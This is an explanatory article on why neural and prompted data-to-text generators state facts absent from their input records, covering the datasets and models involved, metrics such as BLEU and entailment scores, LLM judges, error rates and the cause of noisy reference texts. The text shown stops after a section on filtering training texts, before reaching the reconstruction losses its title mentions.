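# Unsupported facts in text generated from structured records, and whether reconstruction losses prevent them

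## How models turn records into text

Data-to-text generation is the task of producing readable prose from structured data, such as a forecast from weather measurements, a match report from a score sheet, or the opening of an encyclopaedia article from a table of facts. For decades, researchers built these systems mostly from hand-written rules. In the mid-2010s they began to train neural networks on the task, and general-purpose language models now attempt it on request. The newer systems write fluently, but they also state things that are not in the data, such as the wrong founder or headquarters city for a company. One proposed remedy is to train the network so that a second model can recover the data from the text. How well this works depends on the network's input, what the training rewards and how researchers score the result.

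### Records and their texts

The structured input, called a *record*, is a set of named fields, or *slots*, each with a value. Wikipedia's infoboxes, the panels of facts beside many articles, are probably the most familiar kind. *Generation of Company descriptions using concept-to-text and text-to-text deep models* (Qader, Jneid and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of the drink maker Bodyarmor SuperDrink, whose record contains its name, founding year (2011), founders (Lance Collins and Mike Repole), headquarters (Queens, New York) and industry (beverage manufacturing). Each record in the data comes with a human-written *reference text*. Bodyarmor's describes "an independently owned drink manufacturing company" and includes the place, the year and both founders. The record has no slot for ownership, and such mismatches are common.

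A basketball box score is a much bigger record. *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (Wiseman, Shieber and Rush, 2017) shows part of one from a game between Atlanta and Miami. Tyler Johnson's row lists 27 points, 5 assists and 2 rebounds, and Dwight Howard's lists 23 points, 4 assists and 17 rebounds. The paper breaks the table into entries that each hold an entity, a type and a value, such as (Tyler Johnson, points, 27). One game has 628 entries.

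Databases often store facts as triples of subject, predicate and object, and a small set of triples can also serve as a record. *The WebNLG Challenge* (Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three triples about John E Blaha, which list his birth date as 26 August 1942, his birthplace as San Antonio and his occupation as fighter pilot. The reference text states all three facts in one sentence.

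Turning any of these records into prose involves two decisions, which Wiseman and colleagues call "what to say" and "how to say it". The first is usually called content selection. The text about Blaha should express every triple, so only the wording is left to decide: naming him once instead of three times, turning the occupation slot into "worked as", and putting the birth facts in a phrase before the main verb. For the box score, the writer has to choose a few facts out of 628. Wiseman and colleagues built an automatic extractor that catches roughly 60% of the facts it should, and it finds only about 13 box-score facts in an average human summary.

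Older systems used separate modules to choose which facts to include and to decide how to word them. Neural generators usually learn both decisions together, so they produce no intermediate list of chosen facts to inspect.

### The datasets

Six collections of record-text pairs recur in the experiments:

- WikiBio pairs 728,321 infoboxes about people with the first sentence of each person's Wikipedia article. Lebret, Grangier and Auli (2016), in *Neural Text Generation from Structured Data with Application to the Biography Domain*, built it. An average infobox has about 20 fields, and an average sentence has 26 tokens (words and punctuation marks).
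- For the Wikidata biographies, Chisholm, Radford and Hachey (2017), in *Learning to generate one-sentence biographies from Wikidata*, used the same kind of sentence but took the record from Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database. There are 401,742 training pairs. The records draw on 15 slots, and nearly all of them fill between six and eight.
- The Wikipedia company corpus, the source of the Bodyarmor example, covers about 51,000 companies. Records are thin (4.5 filled slots on average), most texts run from one to five sentences, and Qader and colleagues themselves call the two "only loosely correlated".
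- RotoWire has box scores for about 4,900 basketball games. Professional writers produced the summaries, which average 337 words, some thirteen times the length of a WikiBio sentence.
- The E2E dataset describes restaurants. Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2017), in *The E2E Dataset*, showed crowd workers pictures that stood for records of three to eight slots (name, food, price range and so on) and collected their descriptions. The final version has 51,426 texts for 6,039 records, according to *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019), which reports on a competition that used the data.
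- WebNLG has 25,298 texts for 9,674 sets of one to seven triples. The 2020 edition, as *Towards Computationally Verifiable Semantic Grounding for Language Models* (2022) explains, added Russian and also the reverse task, turning text into triples.

### The encoder-decoder

Most of the neural generators in the early experiments are encoder-decoders with attention. These networks take a sequence as input, so the first step is to flatten the record into one. Chisholm and colleagues turn the entry for a Finnish squash player into a string of alternating slot names and values that begins `TITLE mathias tuomi` and ends `CITIZENSHIP finland`.

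The *encoder* processes this string and outputs one vector $h_j$ for each position $j$, a list of numbers that represents the token there in its context. The *decoder* then produces the text one word at a time. Before word $i$, the attention mechanism works out which parts of the record are relevant:

$$e_{ij} = a(s_{i-1}, h_j), \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}, \qquad c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

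Here $s_{i-1}$ is the decoder's state after the previous word, and $a$ is a small network that scores how well position $j$ matches that state. The middle formula turns the scores into weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that sum to one, and $c_i$ is the weighted average of the encoder's vectors. The decoder uses $c_i$ and its own state to compute a probability for every word in its vocabulary. If the text so far ends in "based in", a well-trained network should put most of the weight on the headquarters slot.

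The architecture of a plain encoder-decoder does not guarantee that the text will match the record. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* points out that training does not explicitly teach the model to attend to each slot exactly once. The model can also output any word in its vocabulary at every step, including the names of cities that are not in the record.

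Many generators add a *copy mechanism*, which lets the decoder take a word straight from the record. In the version that Qader and colleagues adopted, the probability of a word $w$ at step $i$ is

$$P(w) = p_{\text{gen}}\,P_{\text{vocab}}(w) + (1 - p_{\text{gen}}) \sum_{j:\,x_j = w} \alpha_{ij}$$

where $x_j$ is the record's token at position $j$, $P_{\text{vocab}}$ is the ordinary distribution over the vocabulary, and $p_{\text{gen}}$, a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each step, sets the balance between the two routes. Copying helps a lot with rare names such as "Repole", which the vocabulary may lack. It does not close the vocabulary route.

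### Training on the next word

The network starts with random weights and learns from record-text pairs. For a single pair, the standard loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is the negative log-likelihood of the reference text:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the record, $y_1, \ldots, y_T$ are the $T$ words of the reference text, and $\theta$ is the network's weights. $p_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}, x)$ is the probability that the network assigns to the actual next word, given the record and the words before it. A word with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a word with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training adjusts $\theta$ in small steps, over many passes through the data, to lower the total.

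The loss has no term that measures whether the text is true. Lebret and colleagues noted that their own generator's loss penalizes a wrong nationality no more than a wrong "a" or "the". The loss also rewards the network equally for predicting "independently owned" and "Queens", although only "Queens" is in Bodyarmor's record.

During training, the words $y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}$ in the formula come from the reference text, even where the network would have predicted different ones. This practice, called *teacher forcing*, makes training fast and stable because a wrong prediction early in a sentence does not disrupt the rest of the example. When the trained model is used, there is no reference text, so the decoder continues from its own earlier words, including any mistakes.

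### Choosing the words

A trained network supplies probabilities, and a separate procedure called *decoding* uses them to pick a text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable word at each step. Beam search keeps the $K$ most probable partial texts, extends each of them, and again keeps the $K$ most probable.

Greedy decoding and beam search can produce different text. Suppose a generator gives "Bodyarmor" a probability of 0.6 as the first word and "Founded" 0.4. If the most probable next word is "SuperDrink" at 0.5 after "Bodyarmor" and "in" at 0.9 after "Founded", the two pairs have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.36. Greedy decoding chooses "Bodyarmor" first and so produces the less probable pair, while beam search with a width of two keeps both first words and finds "Founded in".

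Lebret and colleagues got their best validation scores with a beam size of $K = 5$. A better search finds text to which the network assigns a higher probability, but it does not check that text against the record. On RotoWire, Wiseman and colleagues compared greedy decoding with a beam of five for two generators that copy in different ways. Of the facts extracted from the generated text, the share found in the box score rose from 69% to 71% with the beam for one generator and fell from 48% to 47% for the other, so the search procedure seems to have had little to do with the errors.

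### Prompting a large language model

A large language model can do the same job without this task-specific training. It has been trained to predict the next word in a vast body of general text, and then to follow instructions. The user pastes the record into the prompt with a request such as "describe this product", and the model writes a description. Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026) note in *From Tables to Quantified Statements* that such models now perform strongly on structured data without fine-tuning or large collections of reference texts.

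*Beyond Traditional Benchmarks* (2024) used one prompt template for five kinds of record, including weather data, phone specifications and ice hockey games, in common file formats such as JSON and CSV. The researchers prepared the records by removing irrelevant fields, because the models tended to include identifiers and timestamps in the text, and by adding units, because the models otherwise guessed them. A prompt can also include worked examples. *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (2026) placed up to ten table-description pairs before the table to be described.

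Prompting has not eliminated inaccuracies, at least for the models in these studies. In *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, over 80% of the outputs from small open models of 2023 contained at least one error of meaning. Eida and colleagues (2026) asked four open-weight models for quantified statements about tables, such as "most people over 70 are retired". Between 99.5% and 100% of the statements referred only to things in the table, but only 48.7% of those from the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, were true of the table, compared with 90% or more for the two GPT-OSS models. None of the four is among the strongest models of late 2026, and quantified statements are harder than plain description, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a leading model would misstate an infobox.

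### Templates, and what BLEU measures

Experiments usually include a much simpler competitor, a *template system*, which fills gaps in fixed sentences with values from the record. *Data-to-Text Bilingual Generation* (2023) describes a close relative of about the simplest kind, a rule-based program that writes one sentence per triple and copies the subject and object almost verbatim, producing sentences such as "Alan Bean is born in Wheeler, Texas." The prose is stiff, but the gaps can only be filled with values from the record. The fixed wording can still add unsupported facts. The RotoWire template of Wiseman and colleagues ends every summary with the statement that one team will next play the Dallas Mavericks and the other the Bulls, whatever the actual schedule.

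Templates make a useful yardstick partly because the most common automatic score rates them so badly. That score is BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues devised in 2002 for machine translation:

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1, e^{\,1 - r/c}\right) \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the output's $n$-word sequences that also occur in a reference text, counting a repeated sequence at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. The output has length $c$ and the reference has length $r$. The first factor penalises outputs that are too short. Scores run from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply them by 100.

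The record appears nowhere in this formula. Take one of the reference texts that Novikova and colleagues print for a French restaurant, Loch Fyne. It has 15 words. Change only the fifth, so that the sentence reads "Loch Fyne is a Chinese family friendly restaurant catering to a budget of below £20", and the four shares are 14/15, 12/14, 10/13 and 8/12, which gives a BLEU of 0.80 for a sentence with the wrong cuisine. "For under £20, families can eat French food at Loch Fyne" agrees with the record and scores zero, because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference text. (Real evaluations are less extreme, since they pool the counts over a whole test set and often use several reference texts per record.)

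BLEU can reward an unsupported fact when the reference text contains the same fact. *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks* (2026) reproduces an E2E reference text that says a pub serves "Tuscan Beef" for £10.50, though the record lists only English food and a cheap price range. A generator that happened to produce the same dish would get a higher BLEU score for it.

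Published results support this. On RotoWire's development games, 99% of the facts that the extractor found in the template system's summaries were in the box score, compared with 71% for the best neural generator, but the template system scored 6.9 BLEU and the neural generator 14.5. Chisholm and colleagues found a similar pattern with biographies. Their template scored 21.1 BLEU and their plain encoder-decoder 33.1, but human judges preferred the template's sentence for 65% of the people in the sample.

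In the E2E competition, none of the five word-overlap scores, including BLEU, reached a correlation of 0.2 with human ratings of quality or naturalness. According to an automatic pattern check, TUDA, a hand-written template system, expressed the record perfectly in every output. Its BLEU score was 0.566. Chen, a neural system, had a slightly higher BLEU score of 0.586 but passed the same check in only 11% of its outputs, mostly because it left slots out. The check probably overstates TUDA's accuracy, because the system's few fixed phrasings are easy for patterns to match. Crowd workers judged only 74% of TUDA's outputs to be free of missing or added information, compared with 27% of Chen's.

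## What counts as an unsupported statement, and how it is counted

A statement in a generated text is *unsupported* if the record does not entail it, meaning that the statement could be false even if everything in the record is true. An unsupported statement can therefore still happen to be correct.

### Contradictions, additions and omissions

An unsupported statement can be a *contradiction*, which conflicts with a value in the record, or an *addition*, which the record neither supports nor contradicts. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a record with only two slots, a name (Pickwick Hotel) and a price range (moderate). Text that puts the hotel in a high price range contradicts the record, while text that places it in San Diego makes an addition, which may well be true. The survey uses the common terms *intrinsic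 hallucination* for contradictions and *extrinsic hallucination* for additions.

An *omission* is a fact in the record that the text should state but does not. In WebNLG, any missing triple is an omission. A basketball report, however, has to leave out most of the box score, so identifying its omissions requires judging which facts matter.

Whether a statement contradicts the record or adds to it sometimes depends on whether we assume the record is complete. Suppose the founder slot holds one name and the text gives another. Both people could have founded the company, in which case the new name is an addition. But a filled founder slot usually lists all the founders, and if it does, the new name is a contradiction. The substitution then makes the text both less accurate and less complete, because it gives a wrong name and leaves out the right one.

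### Two company descriptions, marked up

*Semi-Supervised Neural Text Generation by Joint Learning* (Qader, Portet and Labbé, 2019) shows what two generators wrote for the same company records, one trained only on matched pairs of records and texts, and one also trained with reconstruction losses on unmatched records and texts.

The record for Federal Realty Investment Trust has eight values: the name, the founding year (1962), the industry (real estate investment trust), the products (shopping centers), the founder (Samuel J. Gorlitz) and three executives. It has no headquarters slot.

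| Subject | Matched pairs only | With reconstruction losses |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "city capital trust trust, inc.": contradiction | Federal Realty Investment Trust: supported |
| Industry | real estate investment trust: supported, and partly repeated | real estate investment trust: supported |
| Products | omission | "invests in shopping centers": supported |
| Founding year | 1962: supported | 1962: supported |
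| Founder | Robert C. Smith: contradiction | Robert Duncan, Jr. and John Epstein: two contradictions |
| Executives | three omissions | three omissions |
| Headquarters | New York City, "cleveland, connecticut" and "cleveland, florida": three additions | nothing stated |
| Other places | offices in New York City and Geneva: two additions | shopping centers in the United States: addition |

The three headquarters conflict with each other, but they are still additions because the record gives no headquarters for them to contradict. The statement that the shopping centers are in the United States is also an addition, although the reference text confirms it by listing several American regions.

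With these verdicts, *precision against the record* (the share of stated facts that the record contains) is 2 out of 9, or 22%, for the generator trained only on pairs, and 4 out of 7, or 57%, for the other generator. *Coverage* (the share of the record's facts that the text states) is 2 out of 8 and 4 out of 8, respectively. The phrase "and investment trust" repeats part of the industry, so it is not counted as a separate statement. Counting it as a separate correct statement would raise the 22% to 30%, and a generator could then improve its precision by repeating itself.

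Sedgwick Group, an insurance firm, is a more awkward case. Its record contains the name, a London headquarters, the industry, two executives, and 1998 as the year the firm was both founded and ceased to exist. The generator with reconstruction losses described Sedgwick as a British insurance company based in London, which is close to the record. It then added two statements that are not in the record, that the firm "was listed on the london stock exchange" and that it had once belonged to the FTSE 100 index. Both appear in nearly the same words in the reference text, so they are probably true and would raise the BLEU score.

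### Supported and true

The Sedgwick outputs also show that a supported statement can be false. The generator trained only on pairs gave 1998 as the founding year. The record supports this, but it is almost certainly false, because the reference text describes a very large broker that another company bought in 1998. The same output says the Saatchi Group bought the firm. The record does not support that statement, and the reference text indicates that it is also false, since it names Marsh & McLennan as the buyer.

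Ji and colleagues use *faithfulness* for agreement with the source and *factuality* for agreement with the world. They note that data-to-text generation has very low tolerance for additions, even though additions can make a text more informative. A reader who sees only the text cannot tell whether the correct name is the London Stock Exchange or the Saatchi Group.

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) tested faithfulness against factuality in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*. They replaced some names, places and dates in triples about Czech and Slovak subjects with others of the same type, so that a faithful text would have to repeat a falsehood. One altered record dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013. Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, which is correct but contradicts the record. Such corrections were uncommon. Across nine open-weight models, the average faithfulness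 score was only 0.05 lower for the altered records than for the real ones, on a scale from 1 to 5. Adding an instruction to treat every triple as authoritative made almost no difference.

Benchmarks that ask factual questions without supplying a source also publish "hallucination rates", but these *closed-book* rates count only false answers from memory. When a model describes a record, a statement from memory that the record doesn't support is an error even if it is true. A model that had memorised more facts would do better on a closed-book test, but it would also have more true facts available to add to a company description. A closed-book rate therefore gives little indication of how often a model will add facts that are not in an infobox.

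### How much inference to allow

Strict entailment rules out some statements that most readers would accept. For example, a record may list a singer's citizenship as United Kingdom and her birthplace as London, and the text may call her English. That inference depends on knowing that London is in England, which the record doesn't state, and on what "English" means, since someone born in London to Scottish parents may call herself Scottish. "Born in England" seems safe if ordinary geography is allowed, but "English" is still a guess, though a good one. Calling Sedgwick British because of its London headquarters is a similar guess.

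"Jazz drummer" is a clearer case of an unsupported statement when the record has only "jazz musician". The musician could play the saxophone, so "drummer" is an addition even if such guesses are often right. Writing "jazz musician" when the record has "jazz drummer" is fine, because every jazz drummer is a jazz musician.

A workable rule allows general knowledge about words, arithmetic and geography, but no facts about the person or company beyond those in the record. Under this rule, a score of 103 to 95 supports "won by eight points". Some wordings will still be hard to classify. Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, list outputs in which "largest city" became "county seat", "language" became "official language" and "club" became "plays for". Each looks like a paraphrase of the slot name but adds information that is not in the triple.

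A statement can also pass the entailment test and still give the wrong impression. *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks* gives the example of a phone that comes in black, blue and grey. "It is available in black color" follows from the record, but a reader would think black is the only choice. The study's annotation scheme has a separate label, "misleading", for such cases.

### From verdicts to scores

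Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (2026), in *XQDT*, turn verdicts of this kind into scores for records made of triples. They label each triple in the record as correct, incorrect or omitted, depending on what the text does with it, and they list every fact that appears only in the text as extra. Then

$$P = \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct} + \text{incorrect} + \text{extra}}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct} + \text{incorrect} + \text{omitted}}$$

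where $P$ is precision against the record and $R$ is coverage. Incorrect triples lower both scores. The F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, combines the two.

Their worked example is a record of five triples about Marie Curie: born in Warsaw, born in 1867, died in 1934, worked on radioactivity, discovered radium. The text gives her birthplace as Krakow, leaves out her death, and adds that she moved to Paris and married Pierre Curie. That makes three correct triples, one incorrect, one omitted and two extra facts, so $P = 3/6 = 0.50$, $R = 3/5 = 0.60$ and F1 is 0.55.

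Some human evaluations report the number of *factual errors* (contradictions), *hallucinations* (additions) and *misses* (omissions), each divided by the number of triples in the record. The Curie text would score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2. Dividing by the size of the record makes sense for misses, since a text cannot omit more triples than the record contains. It works less well for hallucinations, because a long text about a single triple can contain any number of them. The hallucination score therefore partly depends on the length of the text.

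All such counts depend on how the annotator splits the text into facts. In the Curie text, she discovers radium with Pierre. The example includes the marriage as an extra fact but not the joint discovery, though another annotator could reasonably count both. The counts also give a misspelt name the same weight as an invented company takeover.

### Extracting the facts automatically

Counting by hand is slow, so Wiseman and colleagues used their extractor to check RotoWire summaries. It finds names and numbers in the same sentence, such as "Tyler Johnson" and "27". A classifier predicts how the two are related (points, rebounds or no relation), and the program checks whether any extracted fact is in the box score. *Relation generation* precision is the share of distinct extracted facts that appear there. The classifier needs no hand-labelled examples because it learns from the training summaries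 by matching their names and numbers to the box scores.

On the human-written summaries, this precision is 91.77%. Sportswriters make mistakes, but the extractor's own errors probably account for a good part of the missing 8%. The template system's fixed sentences are easy to parse, so its 99% does not mean that it is more accurate than a professional writer. Differences of a few points between systems with different styles are therefore weak evidence that one is more accurate.

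A bigger weakness is that the extractor can only find the kinds of fact that a box score contains. One generated summary described a team winning "in front of their home crowd", which nothing in the data supported. The extractor misses this phrase because it has no number to look up. Relation generation precision is therefore a poor measure of unsupported additions, though it measures wrong statistics reasonably well.

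Wiseman and colleagues also had people count the supported and contradicted facts in sentences from 20 games. Human-written sentences averaged 2.04 supported facts and 0.70 contradicted ones, and those from the best neural generator averaged 3.05 and 1.48. Precision was therefore 74% for the human text and 67% for the generator. The extractor gave 92% for the human text and 69% for the generator with the same settings. Precision was higher for the human text by both methods, but the extractor showed a much larger gap. Neither count includes additions.

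### Scores based on overlap and entailment

PARENT is a word-overlap score that compares the output with both the record and the reference text. It penalizes unsupported words more than BLEU does, but an output can still score points for mentioning Sedgwick's stock exchange listing, because the listing is in the reference text.

An entailment classifier can estimate whether a generated sentence follows from the record without using a reference text. *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* used one on ToTTo, a dataset in which the generator describes the highlighted cells of a table. With no worked examples in the prompt, the 8-billion-parameter model LLaDA scored 11.3 BLEU and 0.78 for entailment. With five examples, BLEU rose to 22.0 and entailment fell to 0.52. The examples made the sentences more similar to the reference texts but,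 by the entailment measure, less faithful to the tables.

The classifier also makes mistakes and can, according to the study, give a fairly high entailment score to a fluent sentence with one swapped name. The researchers checked 30 LLaDA outputs generated with three examples in the prompt by hand and judged 47% faithful.

### Marked error spans

Another approach is to highlight the wrong words. In *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, crowd workers marked stretches of text as "incorrect", "not checkable", "misleading" or "other". The first two labels correspond roughly to contradictions and additions. If a phone's record lists a 320x240-pixel display, "320x320" is incorrect and "produced in Finland" is not checkable.

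Marking error spans shows exactly where a text goes wrong, unlike a single score, but it cannot capture omissions because there are no words to mark. Annotators also find it hard to agree on where an error begins and ends. GPT-4, working from similar instructions, marked about 21% of all words as errors and the crowd workers marked about 22%, but only 6% of words were marked by both. They agreed more closely on the number of errors per output, and more closely still on the average for each type of record.

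In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) compared language models with skilled human annotators on data-to-text outputs and two other tasks. The models agreed only moderately with the human annotators, although they made mistakes at about the same rate as skilled crowd workers. Span annotations are probably more reliable for comparing systems than for deciding whether a particular phrase is wrong.

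### Language models as judges

Most recent studies use a language model to find errors in the text by comparing it with the record. This is inexpensive enough to do for thousands of outputs. The models seem to be good at finding contradictions and omissions but much worse at finding additions.

Priyanka and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. An annotator checked the outputs of two generators on the same 110 WebNLG inputs, and a second researcher settled the disputed cases. Two judge models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash, answered the same questions about each text. One generator, a fine-tuned T5-large, left out at least one triple in 11 texts, of which DeepSeek found 10 and GLM 9. The annotator also recorded 10 contradictions and garbled names, of which DeepSeek caught all 10 and GLM 8. Together, the two generators' texts contained 12 plausible additions, and the judges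 flagged only one.

Efimov-Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap with planted errors. GPT-5.1, prompted as a judge, had an F1 score of 81.7 (out of 100) for omitted triples, 78.1 for incorrect ones and 18.0 for extra facts. The last score probably understates how well it detects extra facts, because it got credit only if it wrote the fact as a triple that matched the answer key exactly, including the name of the predicate. For omitted and incorrect triples, it could copy from the record. Models fine-tuned on planted errors, which had therefore seen the notation, scored up to 82.2 on extra facts.

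One cause of the blind spot may be the judge's own knowledge. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) tested four large models on summaries of documents, and the best reached an F1 of 0.67 (out of 1). The models tended to accept statements that were absent from the document but matched true facts learned in training. They also flagged missing details as errors, despite instructions to check only what the summary stated. The study used documents instead of records, but Sedgwick's stock exchange listing is the kind of statement such a judge would accept.

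People also find additions hard to judge. In the human ratings of E2E outputs that Efimov-Zhang and colleagues used, agreement on whether a text contained added information was 0.10, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) reports agreement of 0.81 among its annotators for incorrect facts and much lower agreement for uncheckable ones. Some of the judges' apparent failures may therefore be disagreements about how much inference to allow.

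The choice of judge can greatly change the measured rate of unsupported information. Kochelka and colleagues had two judges label the same outputs from their largest generators. Kimi K3 found unsupported information in 0.6% to 0.7% of them, depending on whether the generator had classified the record as factual, fictional or counterfactual. DeepSeek V4 Pro found it in 3.2% to 10.7%. On a separate sample of 108 outputs, Kimi's overall scores agreed much better with human scores than DeepSeek's did (0.71 against 0.35), which is a reason to prefer its figures. However, the researchers treat the labels for particular error types as less stable than the overall scores.

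### Error rates of recent models

The studies from 2025 and 2026 count different things on different data, so their results cannot be combined into a single rate. *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, the first in the table, compared a prompted model with a rule-based program that GPT-4.1 wrote.

| Study | Generator | Data | Who counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (2025) | Llama 3.3 | 100 WebNLG inputs | six experts | 5% of outputs with unsupported facts, 6% with omissions |
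| Priyanka and colleagues | Nemotron-3-Ultra | 110 WebNLG inputs | two researchers | 8% with additions, none with contradictions, 1% with omissions |
| Priyanka and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | 1,862 WebNLG inputs | two judge models | 3.4% or 9.2% with a faithfulness error |
| Priyanka and colleagues | Gemma 4 31B | 1,862 WebNLG inputs | two judge models | 2.4% or 4.5% with a faithfulness error |
| Kochelka and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3.5 122B | 11,388 outputs per model, in four languages | two judge models | 0.6–0.7% or 3.2–10.7% with unsupported information |
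| Song and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 500 inputs of five kinds | GPT-5.1 | 0.12 to 1.05 errors per output, depending on the kind |
| Song and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 500 inputs of five kinds | GPT-5.1 | 0.45 to 2.53 errors per output, depending on the kind |

The rule-based program stated no unsupported facts in the 100 texts the experts checked, and it left something out in 6% of them, the same share as Llama 3.3. BART, an older fine-tuned model, stated unsupported facts in 40% of its texts. A rule-based program works much like a template system, and a language model can now do the tedious work of writing the rules.

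The hand-checked samples suggest that prompted models make unsupported statements in about 5% to 10% of texts generated from short WebNLG records. This estimate is quite uncertain, since nine faulty outputs out of 110 are compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%.

The judge-based figures are less precise than they look. DeepSeek flagged faithfulness errors in 8.5% of Nemotron's outputs on the full test set, close to the 8% that the researchers found by hand. On the hand-checked sample, however, DeepSeek flagged six Nemotron outputs, and only one was among the nine that the researchers had marked, so the two rates agree by coincidence. GLM flagged two outputs, neither of which was among the nine.

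Two systems can also have similar total error rates but make different kinds of errors. On the same 110 inputs, the researchers marked 14 of T5-large's outputs and nine of Nemotron's as unfaithful, which is not a significant difference. T5-large mostly garbled names or reversed relations, while all of Nemotron's errors were plausible additions. Readers are probably less likely to notice these additions.

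Longer and messier records are harder to describe accurately. Song and colleagues reused the test inputs from *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, called Quintd-1, which include weather data thousands of tokens long. In the original 2024 study, crowd workers found at least one error in 61% of GPT-3.5's outputs, and GPT-4, as the judge, counted 2.4 errors per output. Two years later, with GPT-5.1 as the judge, GPT-4.1 averaged about 0.6 errors per output. Because the judges differ, the size of the drop is uncertain, but a large improvement seems likely. Additions were the main problem even for the simplest records in the 2024 study, which were short lists of facts from Wikidata. Texts generated from them contained about nine times as many uncheckable statements as incorrect ones.

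None of these studies tests the strongest models of late 2026 as generators. The newest closed model among the generators is GPT-5 mini, which ran with minimal reasoning, and the open-weight models in both WebNLG-style studies from 2026 ran with reasoning off or low. Kochelka and colleagues include Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but only as candidate judges. Given the trend, a leading model would probably make very few contradictions or omissions on a record as short as Federal Realty's. Its rate of additions is much harder to guess, because automatic judges are weakest at detecting additions and the hand-checked samples contain only about a hundred outputs each.

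## Why models state facts the record does not contain

Researchers have traced unsupported statements to the training texts, rare names, the decoder's usual phrasing, and facts retained from earlier training. Each explanation suggests a remedy, and trying that remedy tests the explanation. The evidence is strongest for the training texts, at least for models trained on record-text pairs.

### Reference texts with facts the record lacks

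People who write Wikipedia articles do not work from the infobox, so their sentences often include facts that it lacks. *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (Rebuffel, Roberti and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the track cyclist Kian Emadi. His infobox has no birth date or nationality, but his reference text calls him British and says he was born on 29 July 1992. An earlier analysis, which the paper cites, found extra information in 62% of WikiBio's reference texts.

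The company corpus has the same problem. In *Semi-Supervised Neural Text Generation by Joint Learning of Natural Language Generation*, Qader, Portet and Labbé (2019) checked 100 random articles containing 868 slots. They could not find 28% of the infobox slots in the text, and 13% of the slots were missing from the infobox. A generator trained on such data learns to omit facts that are in the infobox and add facts that are not. If the 13% is a share of all 868 slots, it comes to about 113 facts, or roughly one per company. The audit seems to cover only facts that fit a slot, such as a founder, so descriptions like "independently owned" would add to that count.

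A small invented example shows how next-word training turns this mismatch into additions. Suppose that 1,000 companies in the training data have no founder slot. All their texts include "founded in" and a year. In 600 of them the next word is "by", followed by the founder's name, and in the other 400 the sentence ends there. If the model gives "by" a probability of $p$ and a full stop $1-p$, its average loss at that position is

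$$-0.6 \log p - 0.4 \log (1-p)$$

This loss is smallest at $p = 0.6$, where it equals 0.67. A model that gave "by" a probability of 0.01 because the record named no founder would have a loss of 2.77. Training therefore pushes the model away from this cautious choice.

With greedy decoding, the trained model always picks the more probable word, so it writes "by" every time, although only 60% of the training texts do. A name then has to follow, and nothing in the record identifies it. The model minimizes its loss by matching how often each name appears in the training texts. If "John" is the most common first name among the founders, at 3%, the model will write "John", which is wrong for 97% of the companies.

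This could explain why a generator gave Federal Realty three headquarters when its record had no headquarters slot, but not the invented founder, because the record names Samuel J. Gorlitz as the founder.

Obaid ul Islam, Škrjanec and colleagues (2023) tested the mismatch explanation in *Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization*. They started with Autochart, a handcrafted set of charts and summaries with no unsupported statements. They used GPT-2, an older language model, to write sentences with no basis in the charts, and inserted these at random points in the summaries. They then fine-tuned one T5 model on the clean summaries and another on the altered ones. In 50 outputs from each model, they found no unsupported statements from the first and 27 additions from the second, which also repeated itself in 43 outputs. The models differed only in the summaries they learned from,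 so the inserted sentences must have caused the additions. But randomly inserted GPT-2 sentences are cruder noise than a biographer's extra detail, so the experiment does not show how much of the problem in real data has this cause.

### Filtering the training texts

If extra facts in the reference texts cause additions, deleting those facts before training should prevent the additions. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also tried this, on real charts from the statistics website Statista. Of 50 human-written summaries, 20 contained information that was not in the chart. A T5 model trained on such summaries made additions in 18 of 50 outputs. The researchers then used an entailment classifier to delete every training sentence that did not seem to follow from the chart. After retraining, only 4 of 50 outputs had additions. In a manual check, the filter failed on 31 of 100 summaries, and the researchers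 blame these failures for the remaining additions.

Crowd workers confirmed the improvement, finding outside information in 38% of the summaries before filtering and 17% after it. Filtering also made the texts shorter, and 28% of the new summaries had just one sentence. The informativeness rating fell from 3.8 to 3.6 out of 5, which is not a significant difference.

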